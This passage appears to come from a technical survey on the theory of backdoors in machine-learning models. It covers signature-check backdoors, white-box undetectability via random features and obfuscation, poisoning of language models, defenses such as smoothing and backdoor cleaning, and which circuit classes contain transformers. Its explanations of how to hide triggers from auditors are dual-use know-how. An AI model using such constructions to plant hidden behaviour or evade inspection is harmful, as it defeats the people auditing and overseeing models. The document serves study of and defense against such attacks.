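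The general theorem requires an even higher degree because it covers every circuit of a given size. For depth 3, 2^30 gates and ε = 2^(−128), Tal's bound gives a degree of 30² × 128 = 115,200, with all constants taken as 1. The bound is therefore useless for inputs with fewer than 115,200 variables.

The learner would also need about 2^128 random examples, on average, before one matched the secret string. Until then, every output of the AND is 0, so every coefficient the learner estimates is 0 too.

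A signature check behaves the same way, because random inputs almost never pass it. Learning h̃ from random examples therefore gives a good approximation to h without the backdoor. When a suspicious input arrives, an auditor can still compare the approximation's prediction with the model's output.

### What a reader of the weights can see

The theorem does not guarantee that the check is hidden from someone who reads the model. Such a reader may recognize a verification circuit with a key stored in it, and can then reject the model or try to remove the circuit. The reader still cannot find an input that passes the check, because that would require forging a signature. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that some versions, such as the depth-4 network, might look more like ordinary trained networks, but they have no proof that these versions are undetectable.

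Separate results prove white-box undetectability, each for only certain training procedures. The 2022 paper proves it for two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights, even if the auditor also has the training data.

One kind of backdoored network uses random Fourier features, which feed random weighted sums of the input into cosines. Hiding the backdoor relies on the assumption that at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. The triggers work only if the trained output layer leaves every input at least a small distance from the decision boundary. TC0 circuits can compute these networks if the weights are rounded to polynomially many bits, because threshold circuits can add, multiply and closely approximate a cosine. TC0 is therefore enough, for this training algorithm, to hide the existence of a backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

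The other kind uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It assumes the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph on N vertices from one with a hidden group of k vertices, all connected to each other, if k is much smaller than √N. This backdoor can turn a negative classification into a positive one but not the reverse.

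### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its outputs. If two circuits of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

The circuits x AND y and NOT (NOT x OR NOT y) always give the same output. Once dummy gates make them equally large, it is infeasible to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator whose security follows from better-established cryptographic assumptions.

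Kalavasis and colleagues construct a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor for any procedure that trains a neural network and then obfuscates it, assuming that one-way functions and an obfuscator for all polynomial-size circuits exist. The trigger changes each input number by at most a chosen ε and brings the model's output within ε of the value the attacker wants. If clean models are normally released unobfuscated, however, an auditor has reason to suspect an obfuscated one.

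The paper extends undetectability to language models by also assuming that an attacker can hide a message in ordinary-looking text. It leaves open whether backdoors in language models can be non-replicable. The definition of an obfuscator limits the size of the rewritten circuit but not its depth, so this theorem applies to polynomial-size circuits in general and does not show that such backdoors can be computed in AC0 or TC0.

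In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues showed how to backdoor a network of any depth by hiding a secret vector in its random first layer. They proved, without any cryptographic assumption, that the backdoored weights are close to the honest ones. The backdoor only makes different inputs produce nearly the same output, so it does not let its owner choose a label. They also note that a developer could use the backdoor benignly, to prove ownership of a model by revealing a pair of such inputs.

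| Backdoor | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | any with room for the check | efficient auditors with queries only | one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | one hidden layer of cosine units | efficient auditors with the weights | lattice problems hard for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU features | one hidden layer of ReLU units | efficient auditors with the weights | planted clique |
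| Obfuscated networks | any network obfuscated after training | efficient auditors with the weights | one-way functions and an obfuscator |
| Random compressing first layer | deep networks with limited distortion | any auditor, up to a small advantage | none |

### Smoothing the model

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* analyzes a way to do this each time the model is run. Instead of h(x), the user computes g(x), the average of h over many copies of x with random noise added. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, then

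|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖,

where e√2 is about 3.8 and ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between the inputs. This holds for every h with outputs between −1 and 1, however maliciously someone built it. A nearby trigger therefore cannot change the output much.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance and the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. The user can measure the actual drop in accuracy on test data, and the paper cites experiments by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in which smoothed networks stayed accurate.

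Smoothing also multiplies the running time. The paper's bound requires about 106,000 evaluations to estimate g(x) to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, or about 1,060 to estimate it to within 0.1. The number of evaluations does not depend on d.

The guarantee weakens quickly as triggers get larger. Suppose a trigger changes 1,000 input numbers by 1 each, a distance of about 32. To keep the two outputs within 0.25 of each other, the bound requires σ to be about 490. If we calculate the overlap between two Gaussian distributions exactly, the 3.8 in the bound becomes 0.8 and the required σ falls to about 100. If the inputs are pixel values from 0 to 255, even that much noise would obscure most of the image.

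Much less noise is enough to disable a plain signature backdoor, because one wrong bit makes a signature invalid. If noise flips each bit with probability 1%, a 1,000-bit signature remains valid about once in 23,000 tries. But an attacker who knows the noise level in advance can design triggers that still work despite it. The defense is reliable only when the user knows a limit on how far triggers can be from ordinary inputs and sets σ well above that limit.

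### Further training and verified training

In most natural designs, a few rounds of further training will not erase the backdoor. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. The signature check rejects every input without a valid signature, so on those inputs small changes to the check's weights do not affect the loss, and training leaves the weights as they are.

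The 2022 paper proves more generally that anyone can replace a network that outputs 0 or 1 with three copies of it and a majority vote, which gradient descent will leave unchanged. Changing a single weight in one copy affects at most one of the three votes, so the output stays the same and every derivative is zero. The result is less worrying in practice because it depends on the hard 0-or-1 outputs, whereas people usually train on the smooth scores that come before them. A model whose loss never moves would also look suspicious.

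Verified training is meant to prevent the provider from inserting the backdoor. The provider gives the client a proof that it ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data, and the client can check this proof with much less work than training would take. A provider who added a signature check afterwards could not produce a valid proof. But producing the proof takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself.

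The proof must also cover the random numbers, because a dishonest provider can run the agreed algorithm correctly and cheat only when drawing the initial weights. This is possible with random features and with the compressing first layer of Bogdanov and colleagues. The client can supply the randomness, demand a proof that the provider sampled it correctly, or have several servers generate it jointly, which works if at least one of them is honest.

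All of this assumes that the client knows which algorithm the provider should run, as a client who pays for computing power may. The paper leaves open the case of a client who pays for expertise and lets the provider choose the algorithm.

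## When learnability gives a defense

Christiano and colleagues studied when a defender can reliably detect a trigger, whether by comparing a model's output with a learned prediction or by any other test. They framed this as a game and called a class of functions defendable if the defender wins with high probability. Their guarantees apply to triggers drawn at random from the input distribution, so they do not cover signatures.

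### The game

The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from the class.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee flips a coin. On heads, the defender receives the description of f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives the description of f* and the trigger x*.
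5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right on heads, and rejecting is right on tails.

The defender can also draw random inputs labeled by the function it received, but never sees the other function. If the attacker breaks the rules in step 3, the defender automatically wins on tails. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

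The attacker must commit to f before the referee draws the trigger x*. Suppose inputs are uniform and each function in the class outputs 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw x* first could choose the f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random string, so that f* removes an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the defender would then get a function that outputs 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

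In the real game, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* has to output 1 there. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 then wins almost every time.

### Unlimited computation and the VC dimension

With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Single linear thresholds on two bits shatter the inputs 00, 01 and 10, but not all four inputs, because no single threshold computes parity. Their VC dimension is therefore 3, and on n bits it is n + 1.

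Christiano and colleagues proved that for a class of VC dimension d, the best defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is larger. The defender can therefore win reliably exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

For linear thresholds on 1,000 bits, d is 1,001. If the attacker may change one input in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If the attacker may change one in a thousand, no defender does better than guessing.

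The defender's method uses a result of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, who showed how to predict a function's value on a new random input from m − 1 labeled examples with error at most d/m. In the example with ε equal to one in a million, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 200,000 examples labeled by the function received, and use them to predict its value on the given input. If all the labels agree with f, this prediction of f is wrong at most 0.5% of the time.
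2. Repeat this with fresh examples several thousand times and take a majority vote.
3. Reject if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

If the defender holds f*, each batch of examples includes an altered input with probability at most 20%. Most batches therefore contain only labels that agree with f, and the majority vote usually gives f's value on x*. Larger batches give better predictions but are more likely to include altered inputs, so the batch size is a compromise.

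The matching attack uses a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. The clean function labels the d − 1 rare inputs at random, and f* flips only the label of the trigger. The labels are still random after the flip, so whenever the referee draws a rare input, the defender can only guess. In the example, the rare inputs have total probability 0.1%, which lowers the defender's chance of winning by 0.05 percentage points.

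In a second method from the same paper, the defender draws one function at random from the class instead of retraining on examples. Functions close to the received one get exponentially more weight in the draw. The defender then checks whether the two functions agree on the given input. Changing f into f* barely changes the distribution, so the drawn function is about as likely to give the clean value whether the defender received f or f*. With a suitable starting distribution over the class, the failure probability is only about log(1/(dε)) times the first method's.

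### Efficient defense and efficient learning

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if, for some fixed polynomial p, a polynomial-time defender reaches any confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). They prove that a class is efficiently defendable if it has an efficient learner in Valiant's sense, which must work under every distribution. The defender uses this learner in place of the slow prediction method. For example, single linear thresholds are efficiently defendable because linear programming can learn them efficiently.

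A function class can have a defense without being efficiently learnable if programs can consult a shared random function. For example, suppose each n-bit key selects its own random function on n-bit inputs. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions. But any two of them differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and a defender who always accepts wins.

The attacker has more options if each function may also store one exceptional input on which it gives a fixed answer. The class is still defendable, because the defender can read the function's description and check whether the given input is the stored one. The converse also fails without the shared random function if the functions may use enormous lookup tables. For efficiently computable functions, Christiano and colleagues only conjecture that it fails, assuming one-way functions exist. A pseudorandom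 function is a natural substitute for the random one, but two of its keys might give nearly identical functions, a case their proof does not cover.

Decision trees are a more natural example where defending takes less computation than learning. When inputs are uniformly distributed, the defender can evaluate the tree once on the given input, count the distinct variables on the path to the leaf, and reject the input if there are too many. For a tree with at most 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the cutoff is 17 variables.

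The method rarely rejects a clean pair. If a leaf has 17 variables on its path, a random input reaches it with probability 2^(−17), so the probability of reaching any leaf with 17 or more variables on its path is below 1%.

For the backdoored pair, suppose x* reaches a leaf with a variables on its path in f and a leaf with b variables on its path in f*. The two trees give different answers on every input that follows both paths. At least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs follow both paths, and this fraction cannot exceed ε. If ε is below 10^(−10), a + b must be at least 34. Since x* is random, a is almost always 16 or less, so b is almost always at least 18 and the defender rejects.

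This method uses no random examples. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples.

### Why polynomial-size circuits are not defendable

The class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. Christiano and colleagues prove this using a puncturable pseudorandom function F. Puncturing its key K at an input x* produces a key that computes F_K everywhere except at x*. The value F_K(x*) still looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key.

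The tree construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali has this property. Replacing the root's label with the labels of the nodes 0, 11 and 100 punctures the key at input 101. These labels are enough to compute every leaf except 101, because each label determines the subtree below it.

In the attack, F_K has one output bit and the inputs are uniform. The clean function f is an obfuscated circuit for F_K. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated circuit that contains the key punctured at x* and a stored bit, the opposite of F_K(x*), which it outputs on x*. The two functions differ only at x*.

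The proof moves from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

1. Replace the fresh random input with x*. Since f does not depend on x*, both pairs have the same distribution.
2. Replace the circuit inside f with one that contains the punctured key and the correct answer on x*. The outputs stay the same, so obfuscation hides the change.
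3. Flip the stored answer. Someone who noticed this could tell F_K(x*) from its opposite using only the punctured key, which the definition of puncturing rules out.

An efficient defender's chance of winning therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most a negligible amount. A defender with unlimited computation could easily catch the same backdoor, because ε is only 2^(−n) and circuits of a fixed polynomial size have polynomial VC dimension.

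### What follows for AC0

Christiano and colleagues do not discuss AC0, but their argument extends to it when inputs are uniform. The derivation below is not from their paper.

Suppose the low-degree learner of Linial and colleagues needs N random examples to learn the class of circuits of some fixed depth and polynomial size. The defender draws N examples, labels them with the function it received, learns a predictor from them, and rejects if the predictor and the function disagree on the given input.

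If the defender holds f*, the probability that any of the N examples is an altered input is at most εN. If none is, all the labels agree with f, and the learner produces the same predictor it would have produced from f. This predictor does not depend on x*, and x* is uniformly random, so the predictor is as likely to be wrong on x* as on any other random input. If the learner fails with probability at most η and otherwise produces a predictor with error at most η, the defender fails with probability at most 2η on the clean pair and at most 2η + εN on the backdoored one.

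The earlier example, with 100 input bits and a cutoff at degree 3, needed about 1.5 billion examples for 10% error and a 1% chance of failure. If the attacker may change at most one input in 100 billion, εN is 1.5%, and the defender wins at least 88% of the time. This bound applies to functions with at most 5% of their weight above degree 3. For AC0 in general, N is quasi-polynomial, so the defender's running time is too, and ε must be smaller than 1 divided by a quasi-polynomial. A backdoor that changes a single input is well within this limit once n is large.

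AC0 therefore has a quasi-polynomial defense under uniform inputs, but this does not show that it is efficiently defendable in the paper's sense. Kharitonov's hardness result for learning AC0 does not rule this out, because a polynomial-time defense might work without learning, as one does for decision trees.

The game also makes half of the inputs triggers, far more than there would be in practice. If one input in a million is a trigger and the predictor is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, the comparison raises about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches.

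Extending the argument to AC0[p] takes more care, because the known learner for that class chooses its queries. A defender who has the circuit's description can answer them by running the circuit, but if the function is backdoored, the answers come from f*. The attacker knows the learner and could alter f on inputs that the learner is especially likely to query. The argument works only if the queries are spread widely enough over all inputs that this doesn't help the attacker.

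### Why signature triggers escape

The game's rules exclude signature backdoors. A random x* almost never contains a valid signature, so the backdoored model gives the same output on x* as the clean model, which breaks the rule in step 3. A class can therefore be defendable and still contain signature backdoors.

The class of 3-CNFs, for example, is efficiently defendable by the theorem on learnable classes, since Valiant gave an efficient learner for it in 1984. The learner starts with every possible clause of at most three literals and deletes each one that is false on an example labeled 1. Yet a 3-CNF can check signatures and approve only applicants whose applications are signed.

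The comparison may still catch a signed input, but this is not guaranteed. In the 3-CNF example, the learner sees no approvals among random applications, so its predictor always answers 0 and the comparison flags every signed application. A more typical predictor makes some errors, which an attacker with the key can exploit. Suppose it wrongly approves 1% of bad applications, and small changes to an application can change whether it makes this error. The attacker can learn a similar predictor from random examples, try variants of a bad application until this predictor approves one, which takes about 100 tries, and then sign that variant. The model and the defender's predictor would then probably both approve it, so the comparison would not flag it.

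This evasion works only when the predictor makes errors. If the defender can recover the clean function exactly, the comparison detects every trigger, no matter how the attacker chose it.

### Is TC0 defendable?

If factoring is hard, TC0 contains strong pseudorandom functions, so efficient learning cannot defend all of TC0. This does not rule out other defenses, because the defender has the circuit and has to judge only one input. The example with random functions also shows that a class can be defendable without being learnable.

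The attacker must also hide the exception. Suppose f is a TC0 circuit for F_K, and f* adds an AND gate that recognizes x* and flips the answer. A defender can run f* on many random inputs, record the values at each gate, and notice that this gate outputs 1 on the given input but never on the random ones.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense of this kind mechanistic, since it examines how the function computes its answer. They also give an example by Thomas Read that defeats this particular test. On four bits, let f be x₃ AND x₄, and let f* be

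(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃.

The two formulas agree on every input except 1110. The same pattern gives two formulas that disagree on only one input for any length n. At every gate of f*, each combination of input values occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any gate. A defender might first rewrite f* as (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄), whose first term is rarely true when n is large, but there is no known general method for finding such a rewriting.

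Obfuscation would hide the exception from every efficient test, but within TC0 this would take an obfuscator whose output circuits have constant depth.

Christiano and colleagues leave the question of defendability open even for NC1, the class of circuits of logarithmic depth. NC1 cannot be learned efficiently if computing cube roots modulo a product of two secret primes is hard. A defense for NC1 would also work for TC0, because an attacker limited to TC0 has fewer functions to choose from. A proof that NC1 is not defendable would not settle whether TC0 is.

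### Removing backdoors without detecting them

A user may not need to know whether an input is a trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn a suspect model into one the attacker has little influence over, if the correct labels follow a simple enough rule. The result holds for every input, including signed ones. Its assumptions differ from those of the game above, as the table shows.

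| | Trigger detection | Backdoor removal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the clean function | the attacker | nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious input | chance | the attacker |
| Access to the model | full description | queries only |
| Correct labels | match a function in the class exactly | may contain noise |
| Goal | decide whether the input is a trigger | give an output the attacker has hardly influenced |

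The security definition compares the cleaned model with an ideal model that depends only on the data. For any sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, the cleaned model must be almost the same as the ideal one. The ideal model can still make mistakes, but the attacker does not choose which inputs it gets wrong.

The first method produces a whole new model for uniformly random bit strings. It assumes that the labels are close to a τ-heavy function, one whose nonzero Fourier coefficients all have magnitude at least τ. The user then takes these steps:

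1. Query the suspicious model with Goldreich and Levin's algorithm, and list the sets of variables whose coefficients are large.
2. Estimate the coefficients of those sets from fresh, correctly labeled examples.
3. Use the resulting sum as the new model.

The attacker can influence only the list. Suppose that the model and some τ-heavy function each match the labels with average squared error at most (τ/6)². By Parseval's identity, each of the model's coefficients is within τ/3 of the heavy function's. The model's coefficients therefore have magnitude at least 2τ/3 where the heavy function's are nonzero and at most τ/3 where they are zero. A cutoff at τ/2 separates the two groups, so the list is the same for every model the attacker could supply within this error bound.

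For models with two possible outputs, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². The AND of two bits has τ = 1/2, so the model may err on at most 0.17% of inputs. Decision trees of depth at most log n have τ of at least 2/n, so for n = 1,000 the permitted error rate is about 3 in 100 million. The method then runs in polynomial time, while the low-degree algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time to learn such trees from random examples.

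Heaviness does not follow the order of the circuit classes. The parity of all the bits lies outside AC0 but has a single coefficient of magnitude 1, so it is easy to clean. The AND of 20 bits needs only one AC0 gate, but its smallest coefficients are about 2 in a million, and its permitted error rate is below 1 in 10 trillion.

A second group of methods corrects the model's answers one at a time. These methods apply to inputs drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space, where the correct labels are close to a linear function. To estimate the value at a suspicious point x*, the user draws two points on a line through x*, evaluates the model at both, and extrapolates linearly to x*. Suppose the points are at distances 4 and 5 on the same side of x*, with values 10 and 12. The slope is 2, so the estimate at x* is 10 − 4 × 2 = 2. The user repeats this with new lines and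 takes the median of the estimates.

The two points must be drawn so that each, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. The model is accurate on most such points, so the attacker cannot corrupt many of the values used. Smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only near x*, and an attacker could alter the model throughout that neighborhood without noticeably changing its overall accuracy.

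Extending a line magnifies errors. If the two values in the example were 9.9 and 12.1, the result would be 1.1 instead of 2, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.9. The basic method guarantees an error of at most δ if the model is within δ/(20n) of the correct label on most inputs. With n = 1,000, the model's error on those inputs must be at most 1/20,000 of the error allowed in the cleaned answer. If the noise in the labels is benign, an improved method reduces the growth from order n to order n^(9/10) and removes any systematic bias. It uses some correctly labeled examples, which the basic method does not need. The number of queries the basic method makes also does not depend on n.

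For polynomials of degree k, the user draws k + 1 points on the line and fits a polynomial through them. The error can now grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. Ignoring constants, this is about 16 million for n = 1,000 and k = 2.

The user can test whether the model is accurate enough on a modest number of labeled examples. However, the user usually has to assume what form the correct labels take, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is false. Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which implies that cleaning a model through queries is in general no faster than training a new one from random examples if the input distribution is arbitrary. Their methods do not use the model's weights, and they leave open whether access to the weights would help.

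### Follow-up work in 2026

The attackers considered so far can write any function in the class directly into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can install a trigger test only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples installs the test, the training procedure is an efficient learner for it. A defender with equally many labeled examples of triggers and non-triggers can run the same procedure to reconstruct the test. This attacker therefore cannot install a test that no efficient algorithm can learn.

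Kaneko tried this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded. When finding the key required solving a learning with rounding problem, the kind of problem underlying the lattice functions in TC0, both stayed at chance. The theorem gives no method for obtaining labeled triggers, which is the main difficulty for a defender when triggers are rare. It also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or hidden in the randomness of training, such as those in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

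Another approach is to train a classifier whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) does this for Gaussian inputs in n dimensions. It compares its classifier with the most accurate one for which, at every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of the decision boundary. At a chosen distance r, the trained classifier keeps this fraction below a constant times Kr, and its error rate exceeds that of the most accurate one by at most ε. If Kr is at most about ε, the running time is roughly n^(K²/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. This is polynomial in n for fixed K and ε, but the exponent is about 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

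A model with a signature backdoor cannot meet this condition at the distance needed to reach a trigger, because almost every input is that close to one. Lange and colleagues also describe other 2026 work on "testable sanitization", which starts from a supplied classifier instead of training one. The algorithm either rejects the classifier or returns a similar one whose output rarely changes when the input changes slightly. It needs no assumption about the input distribution, but the distance it protects against shrinks by a factor of about √n.

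## Which circuit classes contain transformers

Today's large language models are transformers, so what they can hide depends on which circuit classes contain transformers. The answer depends mainly on how precisely the model stores its numbers and how much room it has for intermediate results. If the precision grows like log n on inputs of n tokens, a single pass through the model computes a function in TC0. If the precision stays constant, a single pass computes a function in AC0 under the usual model of rounding. A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can compute functions far beyond both classes.

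### What a transformer computes

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's width. At first, the list depends only on the token and its position in the input. A fixed number of layers then update the lists, and the model computes its answer from the last token's list.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which gives every position a weighted average of values from other positions. The model computes a score for each pair of positions and makes each weight proportional to e^score. Suppose one position's scores for three others are 0, 0 and 0.69, and the values at those three are 4, 8 and 2. Since e^0 = 1 and e^0.69 is about 2, the weights are about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the average is about 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The second part is a small feed-forward network,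 which updates each position's list separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

This standard form is called softmax attention. Many proofs instead use averaging hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. In the example, it would return 2. Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

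### Why logarithmic precision gives TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. The proof assumes that, for an input of length n, the list of numbers at each position and every intermediate value each take at most c · log n bits for some constant c. This is enough to identify any position in the input but too little to store the whole input at one position.

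The circuit simulates one layer in five steps:

1. Compute the score for every pair of positions. Each score depends on 2c · log n bits, and any function of so few bits has a DNF with at most n^(2c) terms. A lookup circuit of depth 3 can therefore compute it.
2. For each position, add up its n scores (after exponentiation) with a threshold circuit of some constant depth a.
3. Divide each score by this sum and multiply it by the corresponding value. This takes another lookup circuit of depth 3.
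4. Add the n results with a second addition circuit of depth a.
5. Apply the feed-forward network with a last lookup circuit of depth 3.

With n = 1,024 and c = 2, a pair of positions has 40 bits, so one lookup circuit may need 2^40 gates, or about a trillion. That equals n^4, and the proof only requires the size to be polynomial in n.

Each layer adds 9 + 2a to the depth, and the initial lists add 3. If a were 5, the circuit for a 96-layer transformer would have depth 3 + 19 × 96 = 1,827 for any input length.

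Only the two additions use majority gates, and AC0 circuits could not replace them. If a position gives equal weight to all n input bits, attention computes the fraction of 1s, and the feed-forward network can compute majority by testing whether that fraction exceeds 1/2. For 1,001 bits, the model has to distinguish 500/1,001 from 501/1,001, which takes about 10 bits of precision.

### Uniform circuits and higher precision

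The simplest version of this theorem gives a nonuniform circuit family. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a uniform version, in which an algorithm using memory proportional to log n writes out the circuit. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) credits them with a later, stricter version, in which an algorithm can answer any question about the circuit's wiring in time proportional to log n.

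Earlier proofs assumed lower precision and left open whether transformers with exact arithmetic could compute functions outside TC0. Chiang showed that transformers with averaging hard attention cannot, provided that their weights are rational and they omit layer normalization, a common rescaling step. His circuit stores each number as an integer numerator and denominator. Adding n fractions over a common denominator multiplies their length by about n, so after L layers, numbers that began with p bits have about p · n^L bits. This is still polynomial, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length.

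For softmax attention, the result covers any precision up to a polynomial number of bits. The circuit computes exponentials with a truncated power series. To add floating-point numbers of very different sizes, it groups numbers of similar size into blocks and sums each block exactly. The block with the largest sum determines the total, and the next largest affects only the direction of rounding.

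The limits these theorems place on transformers usually depend on unproven separations between circuit classes. For example, evaluating Boolean formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of this kind can evaluate all such formulas. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026) discusses a tree with input bits at the leaves, where every other node takes the majority of its three children. Computing the value at the root is in NC1, and a proof that it is outside TC0 would separate the two classes.

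### Constant precision gives AC0

These results are often summarized as "transformers are in TC0". That upper bound is correct, but a tighter one holds if the precision stays constant as inputs grow. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that constant-precision transformers compute only functions in AC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), notes that this bound holds even if the width grows polynomially.

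The difference comes from the sums in attention. Li and colleagues round after every addition, and a total that would exceed the largest available number stays at that number. If the largest number is 7, adding 700 ones gives the same total as adding 7. An AC0 circuit can compute such a total. For instance, it can check whether the total is at least 3 by using an OR of three-input ANDs, one for each set of three input bits. Negative numbers make the circuit more complicated, but it remains in AC0.

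Other kinds of arithmetic give other classes. If totals wrap around from 7 to 0 instead of stopping at 7, the last bit of the total is the parity of the inputs, which is not in AC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that constant-precision transformers with wrap-around addition are in ACC0. If the model instead adds all the numbers exactly and rounds only once at the end, the sign of a sum of +1s and −1s gives the majority. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) uses this kind of addition and shows that fixed-precision transformers recognize only languages definable in a logic that can count symbols but is strictly weaker than uniform TC0. For example, the logic cannot define the set of strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s.

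Developers often quantize a trained model, rounding its numbers to a few bits to save memory. London and Kanade conclude that a model whose weights and intermediate values both have constant precision is limited to AC0. If only the weights have constant precision, the model can still have the full power of TC0, as long as its feed-forward networks can compute exact thresholds.

Constant-precision transformers do not compute all of AC0. With n positions and logarithmic width, circuits of size n^k can simulate them for some fixed k, but for every k, AC0 contains functions that need more than n^k gates. London and Kanade use this argument for nonuniform families. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Li and Cotterell that, if the width is also constant, these models have exactly the expressive power of a fragment of first-order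 logic with only two variables, which range over positions, and the order relation between them.

### What padding adds

Padding means appending filler tokens, also called pause tokens, to the input. The tokens carry no information, but each one gives the model another position where it can store an intermediate result. London and Kanade proved that, with logarithmic width and polynomially many pause tokens, constant-precision transformers compute exactly the functions in AC0, and logarithmic-precision transformers compute exactly those in TC0.

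The transformer simulates a circuit using one pause token for each gate and one for each wire. The position encodings, the numbers that tell the model where each token is, contain the wiring. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. In the first, each wire's token copies the value at the start of the wire. In the second, each gate's token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feed-forward network turns the sum into the gate's output. With constant precision, the sum is accurate enough to compute AND and OR. Logarithmic precision lets the model count, so it can also compute majority.

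*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers whose parameters don't change with the input length n compute exactly uniform TC0 when given polynomial padding. These transformers use averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision and a causal mask, with no position encodings. The proof uses logical formulas whose variables range over positions in the input, such as "for most pairs of positions i and j, both tokens are 1". For a formula with k variables, the model uses n^k padding tokens (a billion for n = 1,000 and k = 3), one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. Each layer evaluates one more level of the formula.

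Svete and colleagues then determined which design choices matter for transformers with polynomial padding. Precision times width must be at least of order log n to distinguish positions. For a million tokens, this means about 20 bits per position, which could be 20 one-bit numbers or one 20-bit number. Constant precision with logarithmic width gives AC0, while logarithmic precision with constant width gives TC0. More width or precision beyond this adds no computational power, and softmax and averaging hard attention give the same classes. These results apply to families whose parameters for each n can be computed by an algorithm with logarithmic memory. Nobody knows whether padding helps when precision and width are both constant.

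Much less is known about transformers without padding. London and Kanade proved that padding adds power at constant precision in the nonuniform setting, but a similar proof at logarithmic precision would need stronger lower bounds for TC0 than anyone has proved. Svete and colleagues conjecture that unpadded transformers with about log n bits per position cannot compute some functions in AC0 or TC0. Large width may substitute for padding. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Li and colleagues proved that unpadded transformers of polynomial width can compute everything in AC0 or TC0, depending on their precision. However, that analysis lets parameters vary freely with n, and Svete and colleagues list how far width can replace padding as an open question.

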